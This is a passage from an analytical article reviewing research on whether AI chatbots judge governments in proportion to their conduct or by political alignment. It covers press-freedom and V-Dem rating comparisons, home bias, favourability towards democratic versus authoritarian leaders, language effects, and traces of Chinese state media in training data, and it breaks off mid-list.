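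The number of countries usually limits these tests more than the number of questions. Suppose a study covers ten countries, and the three adversaries among them have the largest positive residuals. There are 120 ways to choose three countries from ten, so if every group of three were equally likely to rank highest, this result would occur by chance 1 time in 120. Asking 10,000 more questions would give a more precise measure of how critical the chatbot is of each country, but the probability would still be 1 in 120.

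Refusals can bias the result. If a chatbot refuses whenever its answer would be very critical of the Saudi government, the remaining answers will be too mild. Equal refusal rates across countries do not rule this out, because the missing answers may be harsh for one country and mild for another. Suppose that models refuse 41% of requests, as they did when the Oversight Board asked for opinions, and that criticism in the remaining answers averages 70 out of 100. The average for all requests could be anywhere from about 41, if every missing answer were a 0, to about 82, if every one were a 100.

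The problem is smaller when researchers ask for scores. In Weidmann and colleagues' study, GPT-4o failed to answer only 5 of 9,234 questions and Llama 3.1 only 45.

Forced yes-or-no questions hide how strongly a chatbot leans. Suppose it declines to support any government whose conduct it would criticise at a level above 50. It will say no to governments at 55 and at 95, which hides a large difference between them. It will also say yes at 49 and no at 51, which makes a trivial difference look large. Llama 4 Maverick always said no to supporting leaders and institutions in the Oversight Board's restrictive group, so its answers could not show whether it was harsher on some of these governments than on others.

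Results can depend on whether the model is allowed to call two sides equal, and on the rest of the prompt. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports models' choices between countries' positions under several sets of instructions. In one version, the prompts were in French and told the model to act as a Chinese patriot. Llama 4 Maverick favoured China's position over Britain's in 84.2% of cases and called them equal in 10.5%. With an added instruction against bias, the figures were 73.7% and 21.1%. GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese position every time, with or without that instruction.

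Researchers should test criticism with several wordings and use the same ones for every country. A question such as "How repressive is this government?" presupposes repression. If g is large with one wording and close to zero with another, the average may not describe the chatbot's behaviour with either.

### The same question about governments

Political scientists developed such tests to study how governments criticise each other. The UN Commission on Human Rights had a reputation for judging states by their friendships, and Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, complained in 2005 that governments sought membership to protect themselves or to criticise others. Scholars have argued that the states the Commission condemned had both a poor record and too few friends to block the vote. Research on international shaming more generally has found that states tend to condemn adversaries and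 go easy on friends that also commit abuses.

The Universal Periodic Review, run by the Commission's successor, the Human Rights Council, provides much more detailed evidence. Every UN member has its human-rights record examined in turn, and any other member can make recommendations. Political scientists analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, which began in 2008. They graded severity from 1, for praise or requests for minimal change, to 3, for demands that a government change its behaviour. They then tested whether severity depended on similarity in UN voting, military alliances, arms sales or aid, controlling for region and for the difference between the reviewing and reviewed countries' records on abuses such as torture.

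Both conduct and political ties affected the criticism. Governments were harsher when their own records were better than that of the state under review. They were milder towards states that voted like them, by 0.13 points on the three-point scale for each standard deviation of similarity. A formal military alliance had a smaller effect, about 0.04 points, and military allies still gave each other 1,454 recommendations of the most severe kind.

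Governments' silence created the same difficulty as chatbots' refusals. Governments made recommendations in only about a quarter of possible cases, and they were more likely to speak when the state under review was a friend. The researchers first modelled whether a government would speak and then how severe it would be. This method requires a variable that affects the decision to speak but not the severity, and they used membership of the Human Rights Council. An equivalent for chatbots is hard to think of, because most changes that make a model less likely to refuse could also change the tone of its answers.

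Another part of the design would be easier to apply to chatbots. Many governments review the same state, so the researchers could compare the recommendations that state received. Any fixed feature of the state, including its average conduct, is the same for all its reviewers and drops out of the comparison. A study of chatbots could ask models from American, Chinese and European developers about the same government, and test whether criticism depends on that government's relations with each developer's country. Random errors in a rating would then matter far less. However, the method cannot detect a bias that all the models share, such as the general bias towards the West that critics allege.

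Tests with a single critic are closer to the usual situation with a chatbot. Researchers studied North Korea's recommendations between 2008 and 2021 and found that political closeness was the main influence on which states it shamed and which it praised. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) used American diplomatic cables to make a comparison that resembles a matched pair. During the Cold War period it covers, Freedom House gave Middle Eastern and Latin American countries similar average scores, 4.7 and 4.5. Among countries that imported American arms, the cables mentioned human rights in 5.96% of cases for Latin America and 0.85% for the Middle East. The countries' domestic records can't easily explain this sevenfold difference. However, the figures measure attention rather than harshness, and both groups bought American arms, so the comparison isn't simply between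 allies and adversaries.

### What studies of chatbots have tested

No published study appears to estimate the full equation for chatbots, with criticism as the outcome and both a conduct rating and a measure of alliance as predictors, but several studies contain parts of it.

Loaiza and colleagues subtract the experts' press freedom score from the model's and test whether the difference changes as the experts' score rises. They include a term for home bias but none for alliance. Random error affects this design too, because the experts' score is used both to calculate the difference and to predict it. If an expert panel scores a country too high, an accurate model will appear to underestimate it. With a reliability of 0.8, the difference would fall by 2 points for every 10-point rise in the experts' score, even if the model were perfectly accurate. Reliability across 180 very different countries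 is probably higher, so the distortion should be smaller.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) groups countries by alliance but has no ratings of their conduct. It tested 24 models with requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, varying the nationalities of the user and the affected party across three pools of 21 countries, which were aligned with the United States, aligned with China, or neutral. Models refused more often when either party came from China or one of its allies, even for comparison requests that shifted no power. But they were also somewhat more willing to help reduce the power of a party from the American side than of one from the Chinese side, which a simple preference for American allies would not explain.

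Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that the China-aligned countries were also poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions. Adding a rating of state conduct and national income to the analysis could help separate alignment from these other explanations. The analysis would still measure willingness to help rather than criticism of a government.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) comes closest to comparing models' views with state conduct. It defines bias as the distance between a country's actual characteristics and a model's view of them, which amounts to the proportionality standard. It covers only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and measures their conduct mainly by their votes on draft resolutions that failed. A vote in favour earns half a point, an abstention nothing and a vote against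 minus one point, with adjustments for topic and for how often a country sponsors such drafts. Four models then ranked the five countries on keywords from seven subject areas. They placed China below its baseline rank in six or seven areas and the United States above its baseline in six or seven.

Much of this result may come from the baseline. China ranks first in six of the seven areas, so a model that disagrees with the baseline about China in those areas can only place it lower. The United States ranks fourth or last in all seven, so a model has far more room to place it higher. The scoring also penalises a veto regardless of what was in the draft resolution. On human rights, the baseline ranks China first and the United States last. If Choi and colleagues had used Freedom House's scores there, China would have ranked last, and a model that also ranked it last would have shown no bias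 against it.

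## When chatbots rate countries, do they agree with the experts?

Chatbots' ratings broadly match experts' on which countries are freer, but often differ on how free those countries are. In the largest comparison, six models gave most countries lower scores than the World Press Freedom Index does, and the gap was largest for the freest countries. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if chatbots favored Western states over others.

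### Press freedom in 180 countries

Loaiza and colleagues asked each model all 117 of the index's questions about each country, a total of 21,060 questions per model. For example, they asked whether broadcast licensing in Cameroon is transparent, with answers ranging from "Yes, completely" to "No, not at all". The best answer earned 100 points and the worst earned 0, with the others evenly spaced in between. They took the experts' scores, one for each of the index's five categories, from the 2024 edition. They collected the models' answers in early 2025, so all six models are now old.

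| Model | Home country | Average difference from the index | Share of countries scored below the index | Predicted score where the index gives 20 | Predicted score where the index gives 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | −16.84 | 97% | 10 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 | United States | −16.75 | 96% | 15 | 62 |
| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | −16.60 | 89% | 28 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −16.04 | 93% | 17 | 62 |
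| Mistral Large | France | −11.85 | 87% | 20 | 67 |
| DeepSeek | China | −5.58 | 71% | 21 | 79 |

The paper's abstract gives the range in the fourth column as 71% to 93%, but the text of the paper includes higher figures for ChatGPT and Gemini.

The last two columns come from a straight line that the researchers fitted for each model to predict, from the experts' score, how far the model's score differs from it. With the models pooled, the line's slope is −0.251, so for every 10 points that the experts' score rises, the models' scores fall about 2.5 points further below it. A gap of 70 points between two countries in the index therefore shrinks to about 52 points in the models' scores. ChatGPT's line puts its score about 10 points below the experts' for a country that they score at 20, and about 23 points below for one that they score at 90.

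The gap between free and unfree countries is narrower in the chatbots' scores than in the index, a pattern called scale compression. This counts against the usual complaint that chatbots exaggerate the difference.

The predictor in these slopes is the experts' score, as in the paper's equation, although the paper's table of results labels it as the models' score. A fitted line always passes through the point where both variables are at their averages, so the predictor's average can be calculated from a model's line and its average difference from the experts. This comes to about 56 for all six models. The models' own averages would range from about 40 for ChatGPT to 51 for DeepSeek, so the table's label must be a mistake.

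### Why do the freest countries lose the most?

Loaiza and colleagues' untested explanation is that free countries get more critical press coverage, but other explanations could produce the same pattern.

The simplest explanation is that the models are equally strict with every country, but countries at the bottom of the scale have no points to lose. Suppose that on every five-option question a model picks the answer one step worse than the experts would. A free country with the best answer to every question would drop from 100 to 75, while a country with the worst answer to every question would stay at 0 because there is no worse answer to pick.

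A model might also favour the middle of the scale. In the question about Cameroon, the middle option is "No opinion", which earns 50 points under the researchers' scoring rule. A model that often chose it would raise the scores of unfree countries and lower those of free ones. But a pull towards 50 can't explain why most models rate countries so harshly overall. The average country scores about 56, so the pull would lower its score by only a point or two, while four of the models lowered it by more than 16.

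The form of the question affects the results. When the researchers used open-ended prompts instead of multiple choice, Falcon's slope went from −0.674 to −0.280, and the slopes for all six models ranged from −0.280 to −0.207. Falcon had learned from the same text in both tests, so most of its apparent harshness towards free countries must come from how it handles multiple-choice questions rather than from what journalists have written about those countries.

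That leaves a slope of roughly −0.2 that all the models share. Press coverage could explain it, because the models probably learned from much of the same news. Random error in the index could also explain it, because it makes even an accurate model seem to under-rate the countries that experts score highly. This error is the same for every model, so it can't explain the differences between them. Error alone would produce a slope of −0.2 only if the index's reliability were about 0.8. An index covering 180 countries is probably more reliable than that, although scores for single categories are likely to be noisier than overall scores.

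Noise may play some part. The six multiple-choice slopes, which the researchers fitted to category scores, average −0.34. The pooled slope, which they describe as based on country-level scores, is shallower at −0.251. If they averaged the categories for each country first, some of the error would have cancelled out, which could help explain the difference.

The published results also imply that the open-ended scores were almost exactly as spread out as the experts' scores, and that the two had correlations between about 0.73 and 0.82. When two sets of scores have the same spread but agree imperfectly, each looks compressed next to the other. If the experts score one country a point higher than another, the models' scores are on average only 0.72 to 0.79 points higher. But if a model scores one country a point higher than another, the experts' scores are on average only 0.74 to 0.85 points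 higher. Someone who trusted the models could therefore use the same data to argue that the experts are too hard on free countries.

The press-coverage explanation also fits poorly with the scores for unfree countries. If censorship hides abuses from the models, they should score these countries too generously, but ChatGPT's line is below the index at every level, and Gemini's is below it wherever the experts' score is above 5. Coverage may still explain part of the pattern, but the study gives no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. A direct test would compare equally free countries that get very different amounts of news coverage, such as Britain and Estonia.

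### Home bias

Five of the six models were more favourable to their developer's country than their treatment of other countries would predict. According to the main text, the home bias towards China was 11.49 points for DeepSeek and 9.2 for Qwen, and the home bias towards the United States was 9.53 for Gemini and 8.06 for ChatGPT. Falcon's bias towards the United Arab Emirates was only 1.9.

ChatGPT's rating of the United States was favourable only in relative terms. It scored the country's press freedom about 11 points below the index, but marked comparable countries down by more.

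The paper is inconsistent about the size of these effects. Its appendix gives 26.51 for DeepSeek, 18.02 for Falcon, 6.51 for Gemini and 5.47 for ChatGPT. The figure for Mistral's treatment of France is +2.29 in the text but −2.91 in the appendix.

Scale compression probably explains much of the discrepancy. Comparing a model's error for its home country with its average error elsewhere is one way to measure home bias, but it is misleading if the model underrates free countries more than others. Falcon's average difference from the index is −16.6, but its fitted line predicts a difference of about +1 for a country that the experts score at 30. This measure would therefore show a bias of about 17 points towards almost any country with a score that low, so Falcon's 18-point "bias" towards the Emirates is mostly due to compression.

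Allowing for the slope should reduce the apparent bias of models from China and the Emirates, which have low scores, and increase that of models from the United States and France. The figures in the text differ from those in the appendix in this direction for all five models that appear in both, so the text's figures are probably the adjusted ones and the better guide.

DeepSeek's adjusted bias of 11 points remains puzzling, because the text also reports that DeepSeek scored China nearly 20 points above the index. DeepSeek's line predicts almost no difference between its score and the index for a country rated as low as China, so the adjusted bias should be close to 20 points.

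Home bias gives the usual complaint some support. If an American chatbot scores the United States 8 or 10 points too generously by its own standards, it widens the gap between the United States and China by that amount. But favouring the United States is different from favouring its allies. In a check on 22 countries with the answer options in random order, the Western models and Qwen favoured the United States, but every model was roughly neutral about France except Falcon, which was harsh. If the American models favoured the United States and its allies in general, they should have favoured France too.

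### Two American models, two opposite errors

Weidmann and colleagues ran a similar comparison with V-Dem's questions about democracy. They asked GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 to code each of 171 countries for 2023, using V-Dem's wording. The number of indicators is 54 in the preprint and 53 in the published article. The exercise cost less than €150, and the researchers estimate that human coders would have cost tens of thousands of euros. Both models finished training before V-Dem released its 2023 scores, so neither could have memorised those scores.

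GPT-4o scored countries lower than the experts did by an average of 0.28, and under-rated about 80% of them. Llama 3.1 scored countries higher than the experts did by an average of 0.5, and over-rated 97% of them. The answers to a typical question are numbered from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, so GPT-4o's average error is equivalent to rating a country one step too low on roughly every fourth question.

Both models come from American companies and probably learned from much of the same English-language text. A general Western outlook might explain one of these errors, but not both. Anyone who judged "AI" by a single chatbot would get a very different impression depending on which one they used.

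The average correlation with V-Dem's ratings was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama 3.1. Weidmann and colleagues calculated a correlation for each country across its indicators and then averaged the results. A high average therefore means that the model's ratings tend to match V-Dem's on which of a country's institutions, such as its elections and courts, are stronger and which are weaker. It doesn't show whether the model rates one country above another, such as Norway above Russia.

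Both models' ratings matched the experts' almost perfectly for countries on which the experts agreed. As the experts' disagreement grew, GPT-4o's ratings became more pessimistic and Llama 3.1's more optimistic. Since experts disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries, GPT-4o tends to rate those countries more harshly than the experts do. This is closer to the usual complaint than anything in the press freedom study.

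This result also counts against the press-coverage explanation. If critical journalism gave models too negative a picture of free countries, GPT-4o should have under-rated established democracies, but those are mostly the countries it got right. The two studies covered different questions, and a free press may write more about threats to itself than about, say, the independence of opposition parties. Even so, chatbots don't seem to have a general tendency to penalise free countries when they score governments.

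The researchers examined ratings of Niger and El Salvador on eight indicators, four easy to observe (such as whether the government bans parties) and four harder. For Niger, GPT-4o's ratings were too pessimistic on both kinds, while Llama 3.1 did well. For El Salvador, GPT-4o was closer to the experts, but Llama 3.1 made large errors even on the easily observed indicators. Missing information about hidden practices therefore does not fully explain the errors.

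Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the difference from the experts' ratings to about 0.1, regardless of how much the experts disagreed. This worked because the models' errors happened to run in opposite directions. Averaging GPT-4o with another model that was too pessimistic would not have helped, and Weidmann and colleagues point out that nobody knows the direction of a model's bias before measuring it.

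### What newer models add

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the V-Dem exercise with three newer models. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. JEV, from the company TypeSafe, only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers and writes no text.

Newer models were not much closer to the experts. The average correlation was 0.63 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.59 for Qwen and 0.68 for JEV, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o, which Denney and DiGiuseppe recalculated from the original study's data. The newer models chose exactly the same answer as V-Dem only 51% to 54% of the time. V-Dem had published these scores before the newer models were trained, so some of the agreement may be recall, but the models clearly were not just reproducing the dataset.

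Denney and DiGiuseppe ran Luna, a mid-tier model, with its reasoning switched off, so these figures don't show what the strongest current models would do.

They also recorded how confident the models were, which the earlier study had not done. On average, Luna gave its chosen answer a probability of 91%, but the answer matched V-Dem's only 52% of the time. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its rate of agreement with V-Dem. A confident answer from Luna that a government controls its courts is therefore weak evidence that V-Dem's experts would agree.

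All the models did worse on indicators that had changed since the previous year. This matters for criticism of governments, because people are especially likely to ask about a country after a coup, a crackdown or a disputed election.

Another study looks at change over much longer periods. In *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, used four models to trace this balance through the history of twelve countries. For each decade, a model first listed the main events and trends, then scored both kinds of power from 0 to 10.

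Songhori compared Claude Opus 4.8's scores for the power of society with V-Dem's index of civil society using rank correlation, which is 1 if two series rise and fall in exactly the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.89 for China, 0.45 for Iran and −0.10 for the United States. The American figure is low mainly because V-Dem's scores for American civil society hardly vary. Two series can correlate just because both rise over a century, so comparing changes from one decade to the next is a harder test. The correlations for those changes were 0.66 for China, 0.60 for Iran, 0.26 for the United States and 0.21 for the United Kingdom.

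Claude's scores for Chinese and Iranian society therefore rose and fell at roughly the same times as the experts' scores. A model that treated both countries as uniformly repressive would not produce this result. But a rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, so Claude could have scored Iranian society two points too low in every decade and still had a perfect correlation.

The procedure was also more careful than an ordinary conversation. The prompts included instructions to weigh evidence on both sides and to judge each period by its own conditions, which most users don't ask for.

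The study's other comparison was between Claude's scores for state power and V-Dem's measure of the state's authority over its territory. For most countries, the decade-to-decade changes in the two were almost unrelated. V-Dem's measure is close to its maximum for any state that controls its own territory, so even Iran in the 1880s scores near the top. Claude was scoring something broader, including the ability to collect taxes and run a bureaucracy. Because the question Claude answered didn't match V-Dem's rating, the low correlations are little evidence of whether Claude's scores were accurate.

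### Do Russia, Iran and China fall below the line?

If a chatbot consistently scored Russia, Iran and China below its fitted line, and scored Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the Emirates on or above it, that would be evidence of an alliance effect. Too few results have been published to tell whether chatbots do this.

Loaiza and colleagues discuss individual results only for the models' home countries. DeepSeek and Qwen were favourable to China, while Gemini and Falcon were unfavourable. Gemini's result fits the usual complaint, since its developer is American. Falcon's is harder to reconcile with it, because Falcon's developer is in the Emirates, a US partner with a low press freedom score of its own. Falcon and the Chinese model Qwen were the most favourable to the Emirates. The paper reports no comparable results for Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia or Egypt.

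Such a test is also limited because scores cannot go below 0. ChatGPT's line predicts a score of about 10 for a country that the experts score at 20, so ChatGPT could score that country at most about 10 points below the line, but it could score it far above. If ChatGPT treats adversaries and partners differently at the low end of the scale, the difference is more likely to appear as leniency towards the Saudi government than as hostility towards the Iranian one.

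In the V-Dem study, Llama 3.1 rated 97% of 171 countries higher than the experts did, leaving only about five exceptions. It therefore can't have rated American adversaries in general lower than the experts did, although it may have overrated them by less than other countries. GPT-4o rated about 137 countries lower than the experts did. American adversaries can make up only a small part of that total, but GPT-4o may still have underrated them by more than American partners.

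Weidmann and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could test the complaint directly without querying a chatbot again. They could fit a line for each model and compare the residuals of Russia, Iran and China with those of Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the Emirates. The results would apply only to two models from 2024.

Songhori's data, which are also public, could be used for a different test. They include no Russian or Gulf scores, but they cover Iran from 1880 to 2020. Iran was an American partner under the Shah and became an adversary after the 1979 revolution. If a model scored Iranian society close to V-Dem's level before 1979 and well below it afterwards, its ratings would be harsher for Iran as an adversary than as a partner. The comparison would cover only a few decades on each side, and the revolution changed much more than Iran's foreign relations. But it would hold the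 country constant, unlike a comparison between Iran and Saudi Arabia.

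## Do chatbots favour democratic leaders, and does the language of the question matter?

When researchers ask in English, chatbots give somewhat more favourable answers about democratic leaders than about autocrats. When the questions about the same leaders are in Chinese, the gap is smaller for most chatbots. These findings are about chatbots' stance towards leaders, not the scores they give to a country's institutions.

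### An opinion poll with chatbots as respondents

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 questions about each of 197 states' leaders, as of April 2025. They adapted the questions from opinion surveys such as the Eurobarometer and Pew Research Center surveys. Ten questions are about policies, such as healthcare or the economy. Seventeen are about the leader's character and abilities, for example whether the leader is honest or can get things done. The others cover general approval, emotions such as fear and hope, and the country's prospects.

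The models chose from four answers, ranging from strong disapproval (1) to strong approval (4), with no neutral option. The researchers rescaled each answer x:

score = (x − 2.5) ÷ 1.5

The four possible scores are therefore −1, −0.33, +0.33 and +1. A leader's FavScore is the average score over the 39 questions. A FavScore 0.15 higher than another leader's is equivalent to about nine of the 39 answers being one step more favourable.

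The researchers left out questions that clearly reflect democratic values, such as civil rights, or authoritarian strengths, such as control of the economy. A FavScore therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a Freedom House rating. A ruler who jails journalists but runs good hospitals could get a fairly high FavScore from an accurate model.

For the comparison, the researchers combined V-Dem's four regime types into two groups, authoritarian and democratic. V-Dem does not classify 22 of the small states, such as Andorra and Tuvalu.

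| Model | English: authoritarian leaders | English: democratic leaders | English: distance | Mandarin: authoritarian leaders | Mandarin: democratic leaders | Mandarin: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
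| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

The distance columns give the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores, which is the average distance one group's scores would have to move along the scale to match the other group's distribution. This measure can pick up differences that averages hide, such as one group being more spread out. Here it adds little, because it is never more than about 0.014 above the difference between the averages. The two measures are this close when the democratic group is ahead at almost every level, with its lowest-scored leaders above the lowest-scored autocrats and its highest-scored leaders above the highest-scored autocrats. The gap between the measures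 is largest for DeepSeek and Qwen, probably because both put several autocrats among their very highest scores.

### What changes in Mandarin

In English, all eight models favoured democratic leaders, by an average of 0.17. The two Chinese models favoured them more than most of the American models did, so the preference can't come only from American developers.

The preference is also mild. Llama 4 Maverick's average score for authoritarian leaders was slightly above zero, although the model never supported a leader from the restrictive group in the Oversight Board's yes-or-no questions.

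In Mandarin, the average gap between the groups fell to 0.11. It shrank for six models, most sharply for DeepSeek (from 0.18 to 0.05) and Ministral (from 0.19 to 0.04), and grew slightly for Gemini and Grok. Piedrahita and colleagues report that the change was statistically significant for every model except Claude and Gemini.

All eight models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin, which is how the paper summarises the result, but most also became more favourable to democratic leaders. On average, authoritarian leaders gained 0.17 and democratic leaders 0.10, so about three-fifths of the authoritarian leaders' gain was part of a general rise. Gemini's scores rose slightly more for democratic leaders than for authoritarian ones.

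The general rise may occur because the models agree more readily in Mandarin. For nearly all of the 39 questions, agreement or approval is the favourable answer. The researchers also gave the models the F-scale, a 1950 test of authoritarian attitudes with statements such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished". All eight models agreed with its statements more in Mandarin, although the test is not about any particular leader. This could reflect a shift in values or a tendency to agree. Questions worded so that agreement is unfavourable to the leader would help to separate these explanations.

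Missing answers make some of the scores hard to interpret. Grok failed to give a valid answer to 68.5% of the Mandarin questions, and Claude to about a third in each language. Both models' failures were split almost evenly between the two groups of leaders, so Piedrahita and colleagues think that excluding them is unlikely to have biased the results. But in English, Claude answered between 33 and 39 questions about each of the five leaders it scored lowest, and only 16 to 26 about each of the five it scored highest. Narendra Modi of India was in Claude's top five based on only 16 answers. If Claude skipped the questions on which it would have criticised him, his score is too high.

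The third part of the study asked for role models of 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. On average, 36% of the political figures that the models named in English were authoritarian, compared with 42% in Mandarin. These authoritarian figures included Bashar al-Assad and Fidel Castro. However, a model may take "role model" to mean someone famous. In a smaller test on 20 countries, adding a definition of a positive role model cut DeepSeek's authoritarian share in English from 33% to 19%. It made little difference to GPT-4o's share in English, and Llama's share in Mandarin rose slightly.

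### Which autocrats do the models like?

The paper shows every leader's score as a colour on a map but names only the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring leaders for each model in each language. With eight models and two languages, that makes 16 top-five lists and 16 bottom-five lists.

| Leader | Among the five lowest (of 16 lists) | Among the five highest (of 16 lists) |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela | 14 | 0 |
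| Min Aung Hlaing, Myanmar | 14 | 0 |
| Teodoro Obiang, Equatorial Guinea | 12 | 0 |
| Alexander Lukashenko, Belarus | 8 | 0 |
| Ali Khamenei, Iran | 1 | 0 |
| Vladimir Putin, Russia | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 0 |
| Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, Egypt | 0 | 0 |
| Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine | 0 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Zayed, United Arab Emirates | 0 | 9 |
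| Paul Kagame, Rwanda | 0 | 9 |
| Mia Mottley, Barbados | 0 | 13 |

No model put Putin among its five lowest leaders in either language, and only Ministral included Khamenei, and only in Mandarin. This is some evidence against the claim that chatbots single out Russia and Iran. But a leader outside the bottom five can still score lower than his conduct warrants, and the lists do not show whether Putin and Khamenei scored below bin Salman and Sisi.

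The content of the questions may explain bin Zayed's high position better than his alliance with Washington does. GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen all had the Emirati ruler in their top five in both languages, although Freedom House and V-Dem disagree on whether the Emirates are freer than Iran. He is a close American partner, which could explain the results from GPT-4o and Gemini, but there is no obvious reason for Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen to favour Washington's friends. Many of the questions concern economic management, infrastructure and the ability to get things done, on which the ruler of a rich and orderly state can do well. Qwen's top five in English also included Lawrence Wong of Singapore, another such state.

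The lowest scores don't closely match leaders' relations with the United States either. Maduro was an adversary, but Obiang appears in 12 of the 16 lists even though he is not one of the country's main rivals.

The two group averages are even less useful for measuring the effect of alliance with the United States. The authoritarian group combines Putin, Khamenei and Xi with the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Jordan and the Emirates. A model that gave Khamenei −0.4 and bin Salman +0.2 would produce the same group average if those two scores were swapped. Comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of alliance from that of democracy, because most of America's formal allies are in the democratic group. Researchers would need individual leaders' scores to estimate an alliance effect.

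### Same leader, different language

If a chatbot is harsher on Xi than on Britain's Keir Starmer, the reason could be that Xi's record is worse. But if the same chatbot is harsher on Xi in English than in Chinese, his record can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases. Comparing answers across languages also requires no expert ratings, so neither random error nor a Western slant in those ratings can affect the result.

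It does need a comparison, because a model may be more positive about everyone in one language. The relevant quantity is a difference between two differences:

language effect = (Mandarin score − English score for the leaders of interest) − (Mandarin score − English score for the comparison leaders)

FavScores rose by an average of 0.166 for authoritarian leaders and 0.103 for democratic ones. The effect specific to autocrats was therefore 0.063, just over a third of the average gap in English.

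For example, four models placed Zelenskyy in their top five when asked in English, but none did when asked in Mandarin. His conduct doesn't explain the difference, since it was the same for both sets of questions.

A chatbot whose opinions were proportionate to conduct would show the same gap in every language. DeepSeek's gap was 0.18 in English and 0.05 in Mandarin, so at most one of those figures can be right. The English answers might be too harsh on autocrats, the Mandarin answers too kind, or both might be wrong, and the test cannot show which. It also cannot detect a bias that is equally strong in all languages.

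Translation could also cause differences, since an expression can have a slightly different force in another language. Piedrahita and colleagues had Gemini translate the questions and native speakers check them, which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

### Thirty-seven governments in their own languages

Mandarin is only one language, and China's media system is unusual, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in other countries. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. The language also had to be an official national language, appear in Common Crawl (a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training), and be one that commercial models could write well enough. Thirty-seven countries qualified, from Norway and Japan to Vietnam and Turkmenistan.

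The researchers asked two OpenAI models and two Claude models roughly 134 questions per country about its leaders, institutions and political system, each in both the national language and English. GPT-4o judged which of each OpenAI model's two answers to a question was more favourable to the country, and Claude Opus did the same for the Claude models, so each judge's own answers were among those it compared. The researchers report that using a different judge did not change the overall result. They also translated the answers and showed the judges each pair twice, once entirely in English and once entirely in the national language, so that the judges would not react to the language itself.

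The result for each country is the share of pairs in which the national-language answer was more favourable. A share of 50% means language made no consistent difference, though the answers could still be unfair, for example by being equally harsh in both languages.

The share was higher in countries with lower scores on the World Press Freedom Index. In the freest countries, the Claude models were almost equally critical in both languages, while the OpenAI models tended to be slightly more critical in the national language. The gap between free and unfree countries would therefore be narrower if people everywhere asked about their own government in their own language than if they all asked in English.

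Loaiza and colleagues explain low press-freedom scores by press coverage, and the slightly more critical answers in free countries fit that explanation. They add only modest support, because the effect here is small and absent for the Claude models.

The pattern remained when Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with Chinese and with Spanish in place of English. This matters because English-language media could be especially hostile to less free governments. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages, so it does not just reflect models writing more kindly in the languages of less free countries.

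The relationship is a correlation across 37 countries, and press freedom is also correlated with many other things, including wealth. The amount of text available in a language could also matter. Tajik and Turkmen have little text online, and state outlets may produce most of it. The researchers expect state influence to be strongest in languages that are scarce in training data. Scarcity alone probably doesn't explain the relationship, though, because Icelandic, Maltese and Estonian are also small languages and are spoken in much freer countries.

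The study's main limitation for assessing the complaint about Russia, Iran and China is its choice of countries. The 37 include none of these three and no Arab states, so the results cannot be used to compare American adversaries with Gulf monarchies.

A separate test compared answers to questions asked in Chinese and English about Russia and North Korea as well as China. Depending on the model and country, between 53.5% and 77.8% of the judgements on Russia and North Korea favoured the Chinese-language answer. The results showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. Asking in Chinese therefore tends to produce kinder answers about two governments that are friendly with Beijing and hostile to Washington. This is the clearest sign in these studies that answers can vary with political alignment even when a government's conduct is the same. The test doesn't show whether the English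 answers are too harsh or the Chinese ones too mild.

### How Chinese state media could reach the answers

Waight and colleagues found overlap between Chinese training text and state-coordinated news, which shows that such material is available to developers. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied or repeated most of the text, so removing official sites from the data would still leave much of it.

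Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. This rate was at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, which suggests that their training data included the state material.

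That does not prove that the material changed the models' opinions. To test this, the researchers gave a small open model, Llama 2, further training on one of three collections:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on similar topics and from the same years
- ordinary Chinese web pages that did not match either source of state-coordinated news

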